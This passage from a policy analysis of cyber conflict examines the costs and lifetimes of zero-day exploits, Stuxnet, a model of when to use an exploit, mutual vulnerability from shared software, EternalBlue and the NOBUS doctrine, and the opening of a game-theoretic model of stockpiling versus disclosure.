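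Public figures cannot be used to distinguish between the explanations. A Council on Foreign Relations database that Nye and colleagues cite lists one state-sponsored attack in 2005 and more than 20 a year about a decade later. Escalating fear between states would produce such a rise, but so would more networks to break into and more researchers looking for intruders.

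## What attack costs and how long an exploit lasts

An attacker pays to find a flaw, to turn it into a reliable exploit, and to run an operation that has the intended effect on a chosen target. The operation can cost hundreds of times as much as the exploits it uses. Many officials who fear intrusion nevertheless believe that attack is cheap. In Jervis's terms, they assume that it takes far more than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of offense. An exploit stops working once someone repairs the flaw, so its value depends on how long it lasts.

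Researchers published the main measurements of these costs and lifetimes between 2012 and 2017, when scarce experts searched for flaws with conventional tools and AI systems could not yet do much of the work. The figures are therefore a baseline, not current estimates. Even whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict remains in dispute. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments for each side.

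### From a flaw to a working exploit

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites estimates that programs contain 3 to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, and between a tenth and a hundredth as many after a thorough review. A program of a million lines might therefore still contain 30 to 2,000 mistakes after review. Only some of these are vulnerabilities, and some vulnerabilities let an intruder crash the program but not take control of it.

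The supply of software vulnerabilities is large. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite a count of more than 400 serious problems in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012, and each new version brings new code to search. The average cost of a search is much less clear. A fair figure would have to include failed searches, and successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, as Slayton (2017) points out in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*.

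The cost of building an exploit is easier to estimate. In Ablon and Bogart's data, developers who already had a usable flaw took a median of 22 days to produce a fully working exploit. They finished nearly a third of the exploits within a week, but a tenth took more than 90 days and one took 955. If a developer cost an agency $250,000 a year, 22 days of that person's time would cost about $15,000. The agency would also have to pay for searching for flaws, for test equipment and for adapting the exploit whenever an update breaks it.

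Buyers have paid much more than $15,000. Axelrod and Iliev cite press reports from 2012 and 2013 that the most valuable zero-day exploits could sell for over $100,000, and that the US government was the biggest buyer. According to passages from *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017) reposted online, one vulnerability research firm told the RAND researchers that it charged three to five times the 2016 list prices of Zerodium, an exploit broker. Most buyers and sellers keep their deals private, and these reports are too old to show what an exploit costs in 2026.

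Labor appears to account for only a small part of an exploit's price. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to the exploit's usefulness and to short supply, and conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. The first two expenses are therefore small for a government, so if attack is expensive, the expense must come from the operation.

### What Stuxnet cost

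The best-studied operation is Stuxnet, which targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Axelrod and Iliev, Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits to load itself from a flash drive, spread between machines that shared a printer, and gain full control of a machine. It sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them outright, and kept the control panel from showing the change. It went undetected for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges.

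To do this, the attackers had to understand centrifuges as well as computers. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) explains that engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant without ever putting it on a computer, so hackers can't steal it remotely. An attacker who wants to know how the operators control the pressure in their centrifuges may need human spies at the site, which is slow, risky and expensive. Slayton identifies intelligence as Stuxnet's main expense.

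Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) estimates that the Stuxnet attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defense. At $100,000 each, a price reported in 2012 and 2013, the four exploits would have cost $400,000, less than half a percent of the attackers' estimated spending. Exploit prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of sabotage.

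Slayton also estimated that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to worry much about the cost of the operation. She thinks Stuxnet delayed the program by less than three months, while Axelrod and Iliev put the delay at about six. If a three-month delay was worth a quarter of the program's yearly value, it was worth about $2.5 billion. The attackers could have spent ten times as much as the defenders and still considered the operation worth the cost.

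Malone (2012) reached the opposite result in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, calculating that the defenders spent seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent on Stuxnet. His ratio and Slayton's differ by a factor of about 70. Malone's general model adds up hardware and software prices and the wages of the people who use them, which suits ordinary hacking better than an operation whose main expense was secret intelligence. Slayton's estimate is therefore more convincing, but she claims only that it gives the right order of magnitude, and both were estimating secret budgets from outside.

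They do agree that attackers have a smaller cost advantage when they aim at a precise physical effect, as Stuxnet did. Even Malone put the ratio at only $7 of defense to each dollar of attack for Stuxnet, compared with $424 for the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia.

In his review, the political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that it deserves study because it achieved something many states want, physical damage through a network, and that Russian hackers had since caused blackouts in Ukraine. This justifies studying the case, but one pioneering operation can't show what sabotage usually costs. Cutting off electricity for a few hours probably takes less knowledge than wearing out centrifuges for months while their operators suspect nothing. An intruder who only wants to cause confusion at an American port, and doesn't care what breaks,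 may need to spend much less than Stuxnet's designers did.

### A balance between particular adversaries

Slayton concludes that cyberspace as a whole has no offense-defense balance. She proposes calculating the balance for a specific operation between specific adversaries by comparing the benefit of the attack minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. The result depends on how complicated each side's goals are and how skillfully each manages its technology.

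Slayton accepts that complexity gives attackers some advantage. If both sides search a large system for randomly scattered flaws, the defender is unlikely to find and patch every one before the attacker finds one to exploit. But the defender has complete access to the system, can test it by attacking it first, and can install updates promptly. She thinks most failures of cyber defense so far have been failures of management. The same foreign agency might break into a badly run water company in an afternoon but still be locked out of a well-run military network with no internet connection after a year of trying.

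Good security management protects less against a government than against a thief. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) explain in *The Defender's Dilemma* that malicious hackers weigh the effort of breaking in against the likely gain, so making a target somewhat harder may be enough to put them off. A state intelligence service that wants to enter a particular network won't settle for an easier one, and only a nearly impenetrable system will keep it out. The defender can still make the attack harder and more expensive, but that may not deter an attacker who values the target as highly as Natanz was valued.

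Slayton doubts that anyone can replace these rough judgments with precise odds. Valeriano suggested using wargames to estimate the probability of success. Slayton had asked an organizer of the NSA's annual cyber defense exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took, but the staff did not count them. Recording each attempt would have distracted the players, and the organizer thought the exercise was too artificial to provide good data anyway.

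Buchanan argues that leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance matter more than the facts. In the exchange published by Nye and colleagues, he cites Chinese military doctrine and statements by President Obama and senior military and intelligence leaders as evidence of these beliefs. Slayton agrees that such beliefs create the dilemma.

Buchanan is right that a false belief can start a spiral, but the actual costs of attack determine whether better information could calm it. If attack were cheap in every case, a well-informed government would be as frightened as an ignorant one. Slayton's evidence suggests that a well-informed government could fear espionage a great deal and precise sabotage rather less. Believing that attack is cheap can also help make it so. Slayton warns that states that prioritize offense keep flaws secret, which leaves their own infrastructure easier to attack.

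### How long a secret flaw stays secret

An agency that builds an exploit for $15,000 and loses it within a month has to keep paying for new ones, but if its exploits last seven years, it can build up an arsenal. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how long such exploits stay secret, and their results look very different.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. More than half of the underlying flaws had still not become public by March 2016. Ablon and Bogart therefore estimated how long the exploits would last using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

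The researchers estimated that exploits last an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with a margin of error from about 5.4 to 8.8 years. Individual exploits varied much more. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because a seller can offer the same flaw to several customers. The researchers found no feature of a flaw that predicted a long or short life, though they had too few cases to rule one out.

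Ablon and Bogart also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the same flaws. The median was 5.7 percent of the stockpile in a year and less than one percent in 90 days, but 40 percent over the full 14 years. If exploits died at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13 percent died each year, more than twice the yearly median. Part of the gap may exist because the yearly results varied widely and the median doesn't reflect the worst years. Exploits also die for reasons other than rediscovery, such as when programmers rewrite the faulty code without noticing the flaw. An agency that planned on losing only 5.7 percent of its exploits each year could therefore be too optimistic.

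In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and company records to examine 2,679 flaws reported to software makers, nearly all of high or critical severity. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 21.9 percent for Android, 14.0 percent for Firefox, 10.8 percent for Chrome and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

These figures correct the first version of the study, from July 2017, for which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported a rate of 15 to 20 percent for Android and the two browsers. Herr and colleagues then learned that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing system finding the same flaw twice, or from one person filing several reports. They checked the records by hand and published lower rates for both browsers that October.

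The remaining gap between the two studies has several causes. BUSBY's developers were looking for flaws they could exploit and keep. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws than public bug hunters find, and use different techniques. Automated testing, for instance, often finds different mistakes than an expert reading the code does. The reports that Herr and colleagues studied came from crowds of researchers, many seeking rewards, who searched the same popular programs alongside the companies' own staff. People in such a crowd often find the same easy flaw.

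The two teams also measured different periods. Herr and Ablon noted in a joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), that the choice of period can greatly change the rediscovery rate. RAND's 5.7 percent covers a year. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only between the first report and the patch, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. For some open-source projects, this period may be as short as a week. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, partly because the patch ended the count. If the flaws had stayed secret for years, more people would probably have found them.

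Poor records lower the count of rediscoveries further. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, had been in the code for years when two teams independently found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The higher rate in *Taking Stock* is therefore probably too low for the flaws it covers. But those flaws may be easier to find than the ones an intelligence agency keeps.

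Neither study measures how often rival agencies find the same flaws and also keep them secret, which is what a government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry about this, whereas RAND measured how often flaws become public. The rate of public discovery could overstate the danger, because bug hunters who find flaws are not rival spies, or understate it, because a rival that finds a flaw has every reason to keep it secret.

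A group called the Shadow Brokers gave outsiders a small glimpse of a real government arsenal when it published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Herr and colleagues note that someone had already discovered and patched one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, a rate of 20 percent. They warn against relying on that figure because nobody outside the agency knows how large or representative the sample was.

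### Whether to use an exploit now or wait

The owner of an exploit that might soon stop working is tempted to use it now. This could be dangerous in a crisis, because a government might attack merely to avoid losing the ability to attack. Axelrod and Iliev modeled this choice mathematically. They assume that the owner knows the current stakes but, for the future, knows only how often each level of stakes tends to occur.

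An exploit's persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it. Its stealth, *S*, is the same chance if the owner does use it. The stakes, *s*, are what the owner would gain from using it now. The owner chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high.

Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the present value of a dollar that arrives a year from now. The value of the exploit, *V*, is then:

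V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

In a year when the owner uses the exploit, the owner collects *G* and keeps the exploit with probability *S*. In a year when the owner waits, the owner collects nothing and keeps it with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives:

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year. Let persistence be 0.8, stealth 0.4 and *w* 0.9. An owner who waits for stakes of at least 3 will use the exploit in four years out of six, for an average gain of (3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/4 = 4.5. The numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3, and the denominator is 1 − 0.72 + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the exploit is worth 3/0.52, or about 5.77. An owner who uses it every year gets only 5.47, and one who waits for a 6 gets 2.94.

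The table gives some of Axelrod and Iliev's results for other levels of persistence, with stealth always half of persistence.

| Use the exploit when stakes are at least | Value if persistence is 0.1 | Value if persistence is 0.5 | Value if persistence is 0.8 | Value if persistence is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 | 4.52 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 4.29 | 5.77 | 7.50 |
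| 4 | 2.68 | 3.77 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.93 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.70 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

If persistence is 0.1, the owner should use the exploit at once, even for the lowest stakes, because it will probably be gone next year. If persistence is 1.0, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 4. The formula implies that the owner should use the exploit if today's stakes are greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, the future value the owner can expect to lose by using it. In the worked example this is about 2.1, so the exploit is worth using for stakes of 3 but not 2.

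Waiting is more attractive when persistence is high, when stealth is low, and when stakes are usually small but occasionally enormous, as they often are in international politics. Suppose the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and persistence and stealth stay at 0.8 and 0.4. The best policy is now to use the exploit only when the stakes are at least 8, which makes it worth about 20.3, compared with 16.4 for using it every year. A criminal who steals credit card numbers has much the same stakes every day, so Axelrod and Iliev would expect the criminal to attack as soon and as often as possible.

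The 2017 measurements suggest that most exploits lasted long enough to make waiting worthwhile. RAND's yearly rediscovery rate implies a persistence of about 0.94. The overall rate in *Taking Stock* implies about 0.87 if treated as a yearly rate, which it isn't quite. With stakes set by an ordinary die and stealth at half of persistence, the best threshold is 3 in both cases. Even the Android rate lowers it only to 2. For immediate use to be best whatever the stakes, about half of all exploits would have to stop working each year. The two studies disagree about rediscovery, but both found rates far too low to force the average owner to hurry.

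But a particular owner can face strong pressure to use an exploit soon, even if exploits last a long time on average. An operation that needs four exploits fails if any one of them stops working. If each has a persistence of 0.94 and they fail independently, the probability that all four survive the year is only about 0.78. And if an owner learns that the software's maker is about to publish a patch, or that the target has begun to search for intruders, the exploit's persistence is close to zero. If this happens during a crisis, the low persistence and the high stakes both favor immediate use. A defender who starts removing intruders during a crisis may therefore prompt the attack they were trying to prevent.

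Axelrod and Iliev reason that as more people look for flaws, rediscovery becomes more likely and an unused exploit is less likely to keep working, so owners use theirs sooner and for lower stakes. Prices should also fall, because supply increases and each exploit is worth less. The same reasoning would apply if AI systems did the searching.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several cases. They think Stuxnet probably had low persistence, because it depended on four zero-days, but good stealth. The stakes were high because the goal was to delay an Iranian bomb. All three factors favored using it quickly. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly. Iran presumably accepted the poor stealth because it urgently wanted to show that it would respond to attacks on itself.

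Their example of a mistake is China's decision in 2010 to stop exporting rare earths, minerals used in electronics, to put pressure on Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in other sources, and China lost leverage that might have lasted for years. In the model's terms, China had used a weapon with high persistence and low stealth when the stakes were modest.

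These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Nobody outside the governments involved knows what persistence or stealth they expected, so Axelrod and Iliev sometimes have to infer it from what the governments did. For example, they suggest that China may have used its espionage tools freely either because it expected them not to last or because it expected many victims not to notice. Almost any choice could be made to fit the model this way, so the model is more useful for showing which facts would make a government hurry or wait.

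Volt Typhoon fits the conditions under which an attacker should wait. Some of its footholds lasted for years, so their persistence was high. Using them to disrupt ports or power would reveal them, so their stealth would be low. The stakes would be far higher in a war over Taiwan than in an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev warned in 2014 that a state should not judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees when stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving its best tools for when they are higher.

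The model has only one player, whose only risk in waiting is losing the chance to use the exploit. A real state that waits also leaves the flaw open in its own hospitals, banks and ministries, where a rival may find it in the meantime.

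## Mutual vulnerability between rivals that run the same software

Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when the same unrepaired flaws could be used to harm either of them, as with two states that both run Courier. They are vulnerable whether or not either government knows about the flaws. If only one government knows about a flaw, only that government can use it to attack the other, but its own machines remain open to anyone who finds the flaw later. A patch ends the mutual vulnerability gradually, as owners on both sides install it.

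In *EXTRUST*, a proposal for comparing secret stockpiles, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) assume that governments understand this risk to themselves, and think it likely that several states hold some of the same exploits. If so, each is leaving itself open to an exploit that a rival already has. Any of them could fix this by reporting the flaw to the software's maker, but none knows what the others hold.

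### The comparison with nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the certainty of nuclear retaliation probably helped keep the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. If unpatched software flaws had the same effect, leaving them unfixed might be tolerable.

In *The Paradox of Power* (2011), a book from the US National Defense University, Gompert and Saunders apply some of this reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that a country becomes more vulnerable as it grows more powerful, because the technology and trade that make it strong also expose it to disruption. They recommend mutual restraint based on the fear of retaliation, since neither the United States nor China can fully defend its networks against the other.

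They mean a broader vulnerability than a shared flaw. Each country could seriously damage the other's networks by one means or another, and patching Courier would not change that. In their view, deterrence is necessary when adequate defense is impossible or too expensive and an attack would do great harm. It is possible when the victim can retaliate powerfully, the attacker would lose more from retaliation than it gained by attacking, and the victim can identify the attacker well enough to make the threat credible. They conclude, with some qualifications, that the United States and China meet all five conditions for large attacks on the networks their economies depend on.

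A stockpile of exploits is a poor basis for this kind of deterrence. A missile still works after an enemy satellite has photographed its silo, but an exploit doesn't work for long once the enemy has seen it, so its owner can't put it on display. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, adds in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that verifying that a state had no stockpile would be virtually impossible, and that a state could quickly rebuild one it had given up. An AI model that finds flaws is also hard to use as a threat. In ChinaTalk's discussion of such a model, Buchanan said that it might have some deterrent value, but that a government planning to use it for offense would want to keep it secret.

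Attackers also can't be sure when an exploit will work, how long its effects will last or how far they will spread, Nye points out, because the target may have patched the flaw or may recover quickly. Retaliation is even less certain if both sides rely on the same flaw. Suppose two rivals each hold the Courier exploit, and one uses it to shut down the other's ministries. The victim's engineers work out how the attack worked, and Courier's maker publishes a patch. The attacker, knowing it would strike, has already protected its own machines. The victim can no longer use its copy of the exploit to retaliate, whereas a submarine's missiles still work after an enemy has fired first.

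Gompert and Saunders argue that a cyberattack barely reduces the victim's ability to strike back in kind. This is broadly true, but disclosing an exploit can make it useless without an attack. Nye notes that a victim who publishes an attacker's code, so others can patch against it, may make an expensive weapon worthless. He suggests this could count as "imposed disarmament", and the victim doesn't need to know who the attacker was.

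Retaliation requires knowing who the attacker was, which is harder to establish after a cyberattack than after a nuclear one. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the isotopes in their nuclear material are relatively well known, whereas anyone can write or buy malicious code. Nye mentions the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, which many blamed on Russia until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang as the culprit.

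Gompert and Saunders have a good reply for the largest attacks. Few states could carry one out, and a state would probably do so only during a crisis, so the crisis would point to the culprit. The attacker would also have to bet that its victim wouldn't retaliate on strong suspicion alone. Their reply is much weaker for small, quiet intrusions, which are what states mostly use zero-days for.

Even when deterrence works, it discourages states only from using exploits, so they may still keep them. Gompert and Saunders would let both countries continue collecting intelligence, and each would need a way to attack for its threat of retaliation to be credible. Two governments could therefore deter each other successfully while both left flaws unpatched in their own hospitals' software, where a criminal could find them.

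### Economic entanglement

A state may also hold back because an attack would damage its own economy, even if nobody retaliated. Nye calls this entanglement. It can deter an attack even when the victim has weak defenses and can't identify the attacker.

Nye uses an example from finance to show that governments sometimes reason this way. In 2009, China's military urged the government to sell some of China's huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank.

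Gompert and Saunders describe a similar "boomerang effect" in networks, which they compare to radioactive fallout drifting back over the country that caused it. When they wrote, American systems cleared Chinese credit card accounts, and trade made up about 40 percent of China's economy. A large attack on American networks could therefore have disrupted Chinese payments and exports. They thought Beijing had more to fear politically than Washington, because the Communist Party's legitimacy depends on economic growth. But this danger can restrain leaders only if they recognize it, and few of the Chinese analysts Gompert and Saunders interviewed realized that their country was becoming vulnerable in this way.

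Entanglement does little to discourage espionage, because spying leaves the victim's economy running. It therefore gives a state little reason to disclose a flaw that it uses only for spying. Nye also doubts that precise attacks on minor economic targets would hurt the attacker much.

Entanglement did not stop China from preparing to disrupt American infrastructure, as the Volt Typhoon intrusions show. Entanglement may be one reason why China is not publicly known to have used the access it gained. But China would also wait if it were saving that access for a war over Taiwan. Such a war would probably stop much of the trade between the two countries and so remove much of the reason for restraint. Nye himself notes that trade with the United States did not prevent Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor, and that an American embargo on exports to Japan helped cause the attack.

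### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The best-known case of mutual vulnerability is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. In interviews for the report, one former NSA employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another said that using it was "like fishing with dynamite".

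The agency knew the danger. In the early years, the exploit crashed so many computers that people nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, and hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft. One of the former employees said that if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

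In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the NSA. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers released another set of tools, including EternalBlue, on April 14, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions.

Four weeks later, on May 12, WannaCry began to spread. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with self-spreading code that encrypted files for ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine. The victims included British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices, while the United States mostly escaped. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Buchanan attributed WannaCry to North Korea, though he said it wasn't clear that it was meant as an attack.

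NotPetya, which also used leaked NSA tools, followed in June 2017. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies elsewhere, including the American drug maker Merck and Russia's own oil company Rosneft. In conversation, Buchanan gave a rough figure of probably more than $10 billion for the damage, and he thought NotPetya was still the most expensive destructive cyberattack in history. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports only that WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage.

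After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized governments for "stockpiling" flaws. Fortune (2017) quotes him comparing the leak to the theft of some of the American military's Tomahawk missiles. Unlike a missile, however, EternalBlue could be copied without limit, and a software update could protect computers that installed it. Microsoft had issued that update a month before the exploit's release in April.

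By the time of both attacks, EternalBlue was therefore an exploit for an n-day. The March patch protected computers against it, so much of the damage depended on slow patching. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to spread to patched computers on the same network. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure had worked, since the NSA warned Microsoft and Microsoft issued a patch. He faulted senior officials for not telling the public how serious the flaw was.

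The leak also saved the attackers most of the work, because the Shadow Brokers published finished tools that even a novice could use. With only a description of the flaw, attackers would have needed time and skill to build an exploit.

But the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret made the damage much more likely. If the agency had told Microsoft when it began to use EternalBlue, the patch would have been at least five years old by 2017. Some neglected computers would still have lacked it, but probably far fewer than did when the patch was only two months old. Critics of the agency argued that the United States had still been lucky, because the Shadow Brokers could have published the tools in 2014, before the government had begun to upgrade its software, or at a time when Microsoft had no patch ready.

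WannaCry and NotPetya began with a theft. Studies of rediscovery were not designed to measure the risk of theft, so a government that relied on rediscovery rates would have been estimating the wrong risk. One break-in can also release many exploits stored in the same archive, so a larger stockpile makes a single theft more damaging.

It's unclear from this case whether the NSA should have kept the flaw secret, because the public knows roughly what the attacks cost but not what the agency learned in those five years. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament" and that it was "nonsense" to think everything would then be fine. He was right that attackers would still have had other flaws, but EternalBlue is strong evidence against assuming that a well-funded agency can keep its exploits to itself.

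### "Nobody but us"

Officials have had a reason to think that some flaws are safe to keep, which is the belief that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) can exploit them. If that belief is correct for a given flaw, rivals can't use it against systems at home, even though those systems have it too.

In the Second World War, the United States protected its messages with a machine called SIGABA, while Germany used Enigma. The Allies could break Enigma without making SIGABA any less secure. In *Nobody But Us* (2017), Buchanan contrasts this with the present, when governments all over the world run the same operating systems and rely on the same encryption methods, so a weakness in an enemy's system is often a weakness in one's own. The NOBUS ("nobody but us") approach is to protect communications against every method of spying except those that only the United States can use.

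Some of these advantages are hard to copy. Important internet cables pass through the United States, and American companies that store data from around the world must obey American legal demands. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said that if a weakness in encryption takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit, the agency may judge that nobody else can do so and that it has no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed.

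Buchanan describes a weakness that might pass this test. Many systems that use Diffie-Hellman to agree on encryption keys rely on the same few very large prime numbers. According to one estimate, a computer costing several hundred million dollars could crack one of these primes a year. Cracking the first would expose the traffic on two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, which people use to connect securely over the internet. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA has done this. A rival that understood the method but couldn't afford the computer would be unable to copy it.

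The flaw in Courier has no such protection. An attacker needs only to know about it and have the skill to build an exploit. An agency that calls this flaw NOBUS assumes that its rivals won't find it, steal it or learn about it by watching the agency use it. Buchanan asks how anyone could determine that another nation can't develop the same method.

Two years after WannaCry, the security company Symantec uncovered a case that shows how easily such a judgment can fail. Its report *Buckeye* describes an espionage group of that name, which CERT-EU identifies as Chinese. On March 31, 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 leak, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong using a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. An hour later, it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

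To install DoublePulsar, Buckeye combined two Windows zero-days. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, two NSA exploits that the Shadow Brokers later leaked, relied on one of them. Microsoft did not patch that flaw until March 2017, so for nearly a year a foreign group was exploiting a flaw that the NSA was keeping secret. Buckeye had apparently found the other flaw itself. Microsoft patched that one only in March 2019, after Symantec reported it.

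Nobody outside the group knows how Buckeye got the tool. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt DoublePulsar from traces in network traffic, perhaps after observing an NSA attack. Symantec found less support for the possibility that Buckeye took the tool from a poorly protected server or that an insider leaked it. Buckeye never used the NSA's software for managing its tools, which suggests that the group had obtained only a few of them.

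The Buckeye case shows that rivals sometimes hold the same flaw in secret, though we can't tell from one case how often this happens. If Symantec's main hypothesis is right, the case also reveals a risk missing from Axelrod and Iliev's model of when to use an exploit. In that model, an exploit is stealthy if it still works after its owner has used it. But it also still works if a victim notices it, copies it and says nothing. The owner would then count the operation as a success without realizing that a rival now had the same exploit.

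Buchanan thought in 2017 that the era of NOBUS was ending because adversaries were becoming more sophisticated and companies were building better encryption into their products.

### When one side has more to lose

Two states that run the same software can be unequally exposed to its flaws. Suppose a program runs on 900,000 computers in one country and 100,000 in its rival. A patch would protect nine of the first country's machines for every one of the rival's, which gives the first country a strong reason to disclose the flaw. The rival has less to protect at home and more targets abroad, so it has more reason to keep the flaw secret. These totals are only a rough guide, because one computer in a foreign ministry may matter more than thousands in people's homes.

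In 2011, Gompert and Saunders judged that China depended somewhat less on computer networks than the United States did, and that its communications were more self-contained. They thought this might lead Chinese leaders to believe China had more to gain than lose from cyber war. They expected the difference to shrink as Chinese companies expanded abroad and Chinese forces operated farther from home, where they would have to rely on less secure networks.

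Gompert and Saunders also found that the states most capable of a serious cyberattack generally depend heavily on networks themselves, because the same expertise supports both. North Korea is an exception. It can attack other countries' networks but has little connection to the world economy, so Nye doubts that entanglement would restrain it much. WannaCry fits his expectation if North Korea was behind it.

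### Separate software

A state can also reduce its exposure by replacing the software it shares with a rival, as China is trying to do. Tom's Hardware's *China wants to rid itself of Western tech by 2027* describes Document 79, a secret 2022 directive that set 2027 as the deadline for replacing foreign software in China's IT systems. State-owned companies must report their progress every quarter.

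In August 2026, the government moved part of this schedule forward. The Next Web's *China is removing Microsoft’s Windows 10 from state agencies* reports that the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked organizations to uninstall a version of Windows 10 that a joint venture between Microsoft and a Chinese state company had adapted to Beijing's security rules. ChinaTechNews' *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026) gives the original retirement date as February 2027. People familiar with the order attributed it to data security concerns, but Microsoft said it knew of no security incident. Russia has a similar policy. A 2022 presidential decree barred Russian state bodies from using foreign software in critical infrastructure from the start of 2025.

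The separation is far from complete. China's August order does not apply to private companies, and The Next Web reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. A July 2026 study found Windows 11 on 78.8 percent of PCs worldwide and Windows 10 on about one in six. A serious flaw in Windows would still endanger many Chinese businesses.

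The replacements share code with foreign systems too. The NZ Herald reports that the Chinese operating systems derive from Linux, open-source software that anyone may read, copy and change. Astra Linux, a leading Russian system, is also based on it. American companies and government agencies use Linux widely, so a flaw in its core could expose computers in all three countries. Only flaws in code that Chinese or Russian programmers have added would be confined to their own countries' systems.

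Schneier argued that governments should report flaws because both sides used the same products, and formal models of stockpiling often also assume shared software. Where rivals come to use different software, his argument is much weaker, because each state does itself less harm by keeping flaws secret. If no American hospital runs a certain Chinese program, an American agency can keep a flaw in it secret without endangering patients at home. Once Chinese ministries have abandoned Windows, Beijing likewise has less reason to get a Windows flaw repaired.

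Separate software could ease the dilemma by making offense easier to tell from defense, in Jervis's terms. When rivals share software, an agency that searches for flaws may be preparing to attack or trying to protect its own country. An American agency that searches for flaws in software used only in China can hardly claim to be protecting American computers. But agencies hide this work, so their rivals would seldom see the difference.

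On balance, using separate software removes a reason for restraint and does little to reduce fear. China may have entirely defensive motives for replacing an operating system that an American company controls. But the change still makes Americans somewhat less safe, because China will have less to lose by leaving flaws in American computers unfixed.

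## The choice to stockpile or disclose, as a game

A state that finds a flaw in software it shares with a rival usually doesn't know whether the rival has found it too. Whether it should disclose the flaw or keep it depends on what the rival does, and game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010) modeled this choice as a game small enough to solve by hand. They wrote the paper in the year the United States set up Cyber Command, which made one organization responsible for both attack and defense. They found at least one of the two rivals will almost always keep the flaws it finds, although two evenly matched rivals would both be better off if both disclosed.

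### Two states and one flaw

States A and B run the same software, which contains one flaw. The number *p*, between 0 and 1, is A's skill at finding flaws relative to B's, so *p* = 0.5 means they are equally skilled. The number δ (delta), also between 0 and 1, is the harm each state's public suffers from criminals and other outsiders if the flaw stays open.

1. A finds the flaw first with probability *p*. Otherwise B does.
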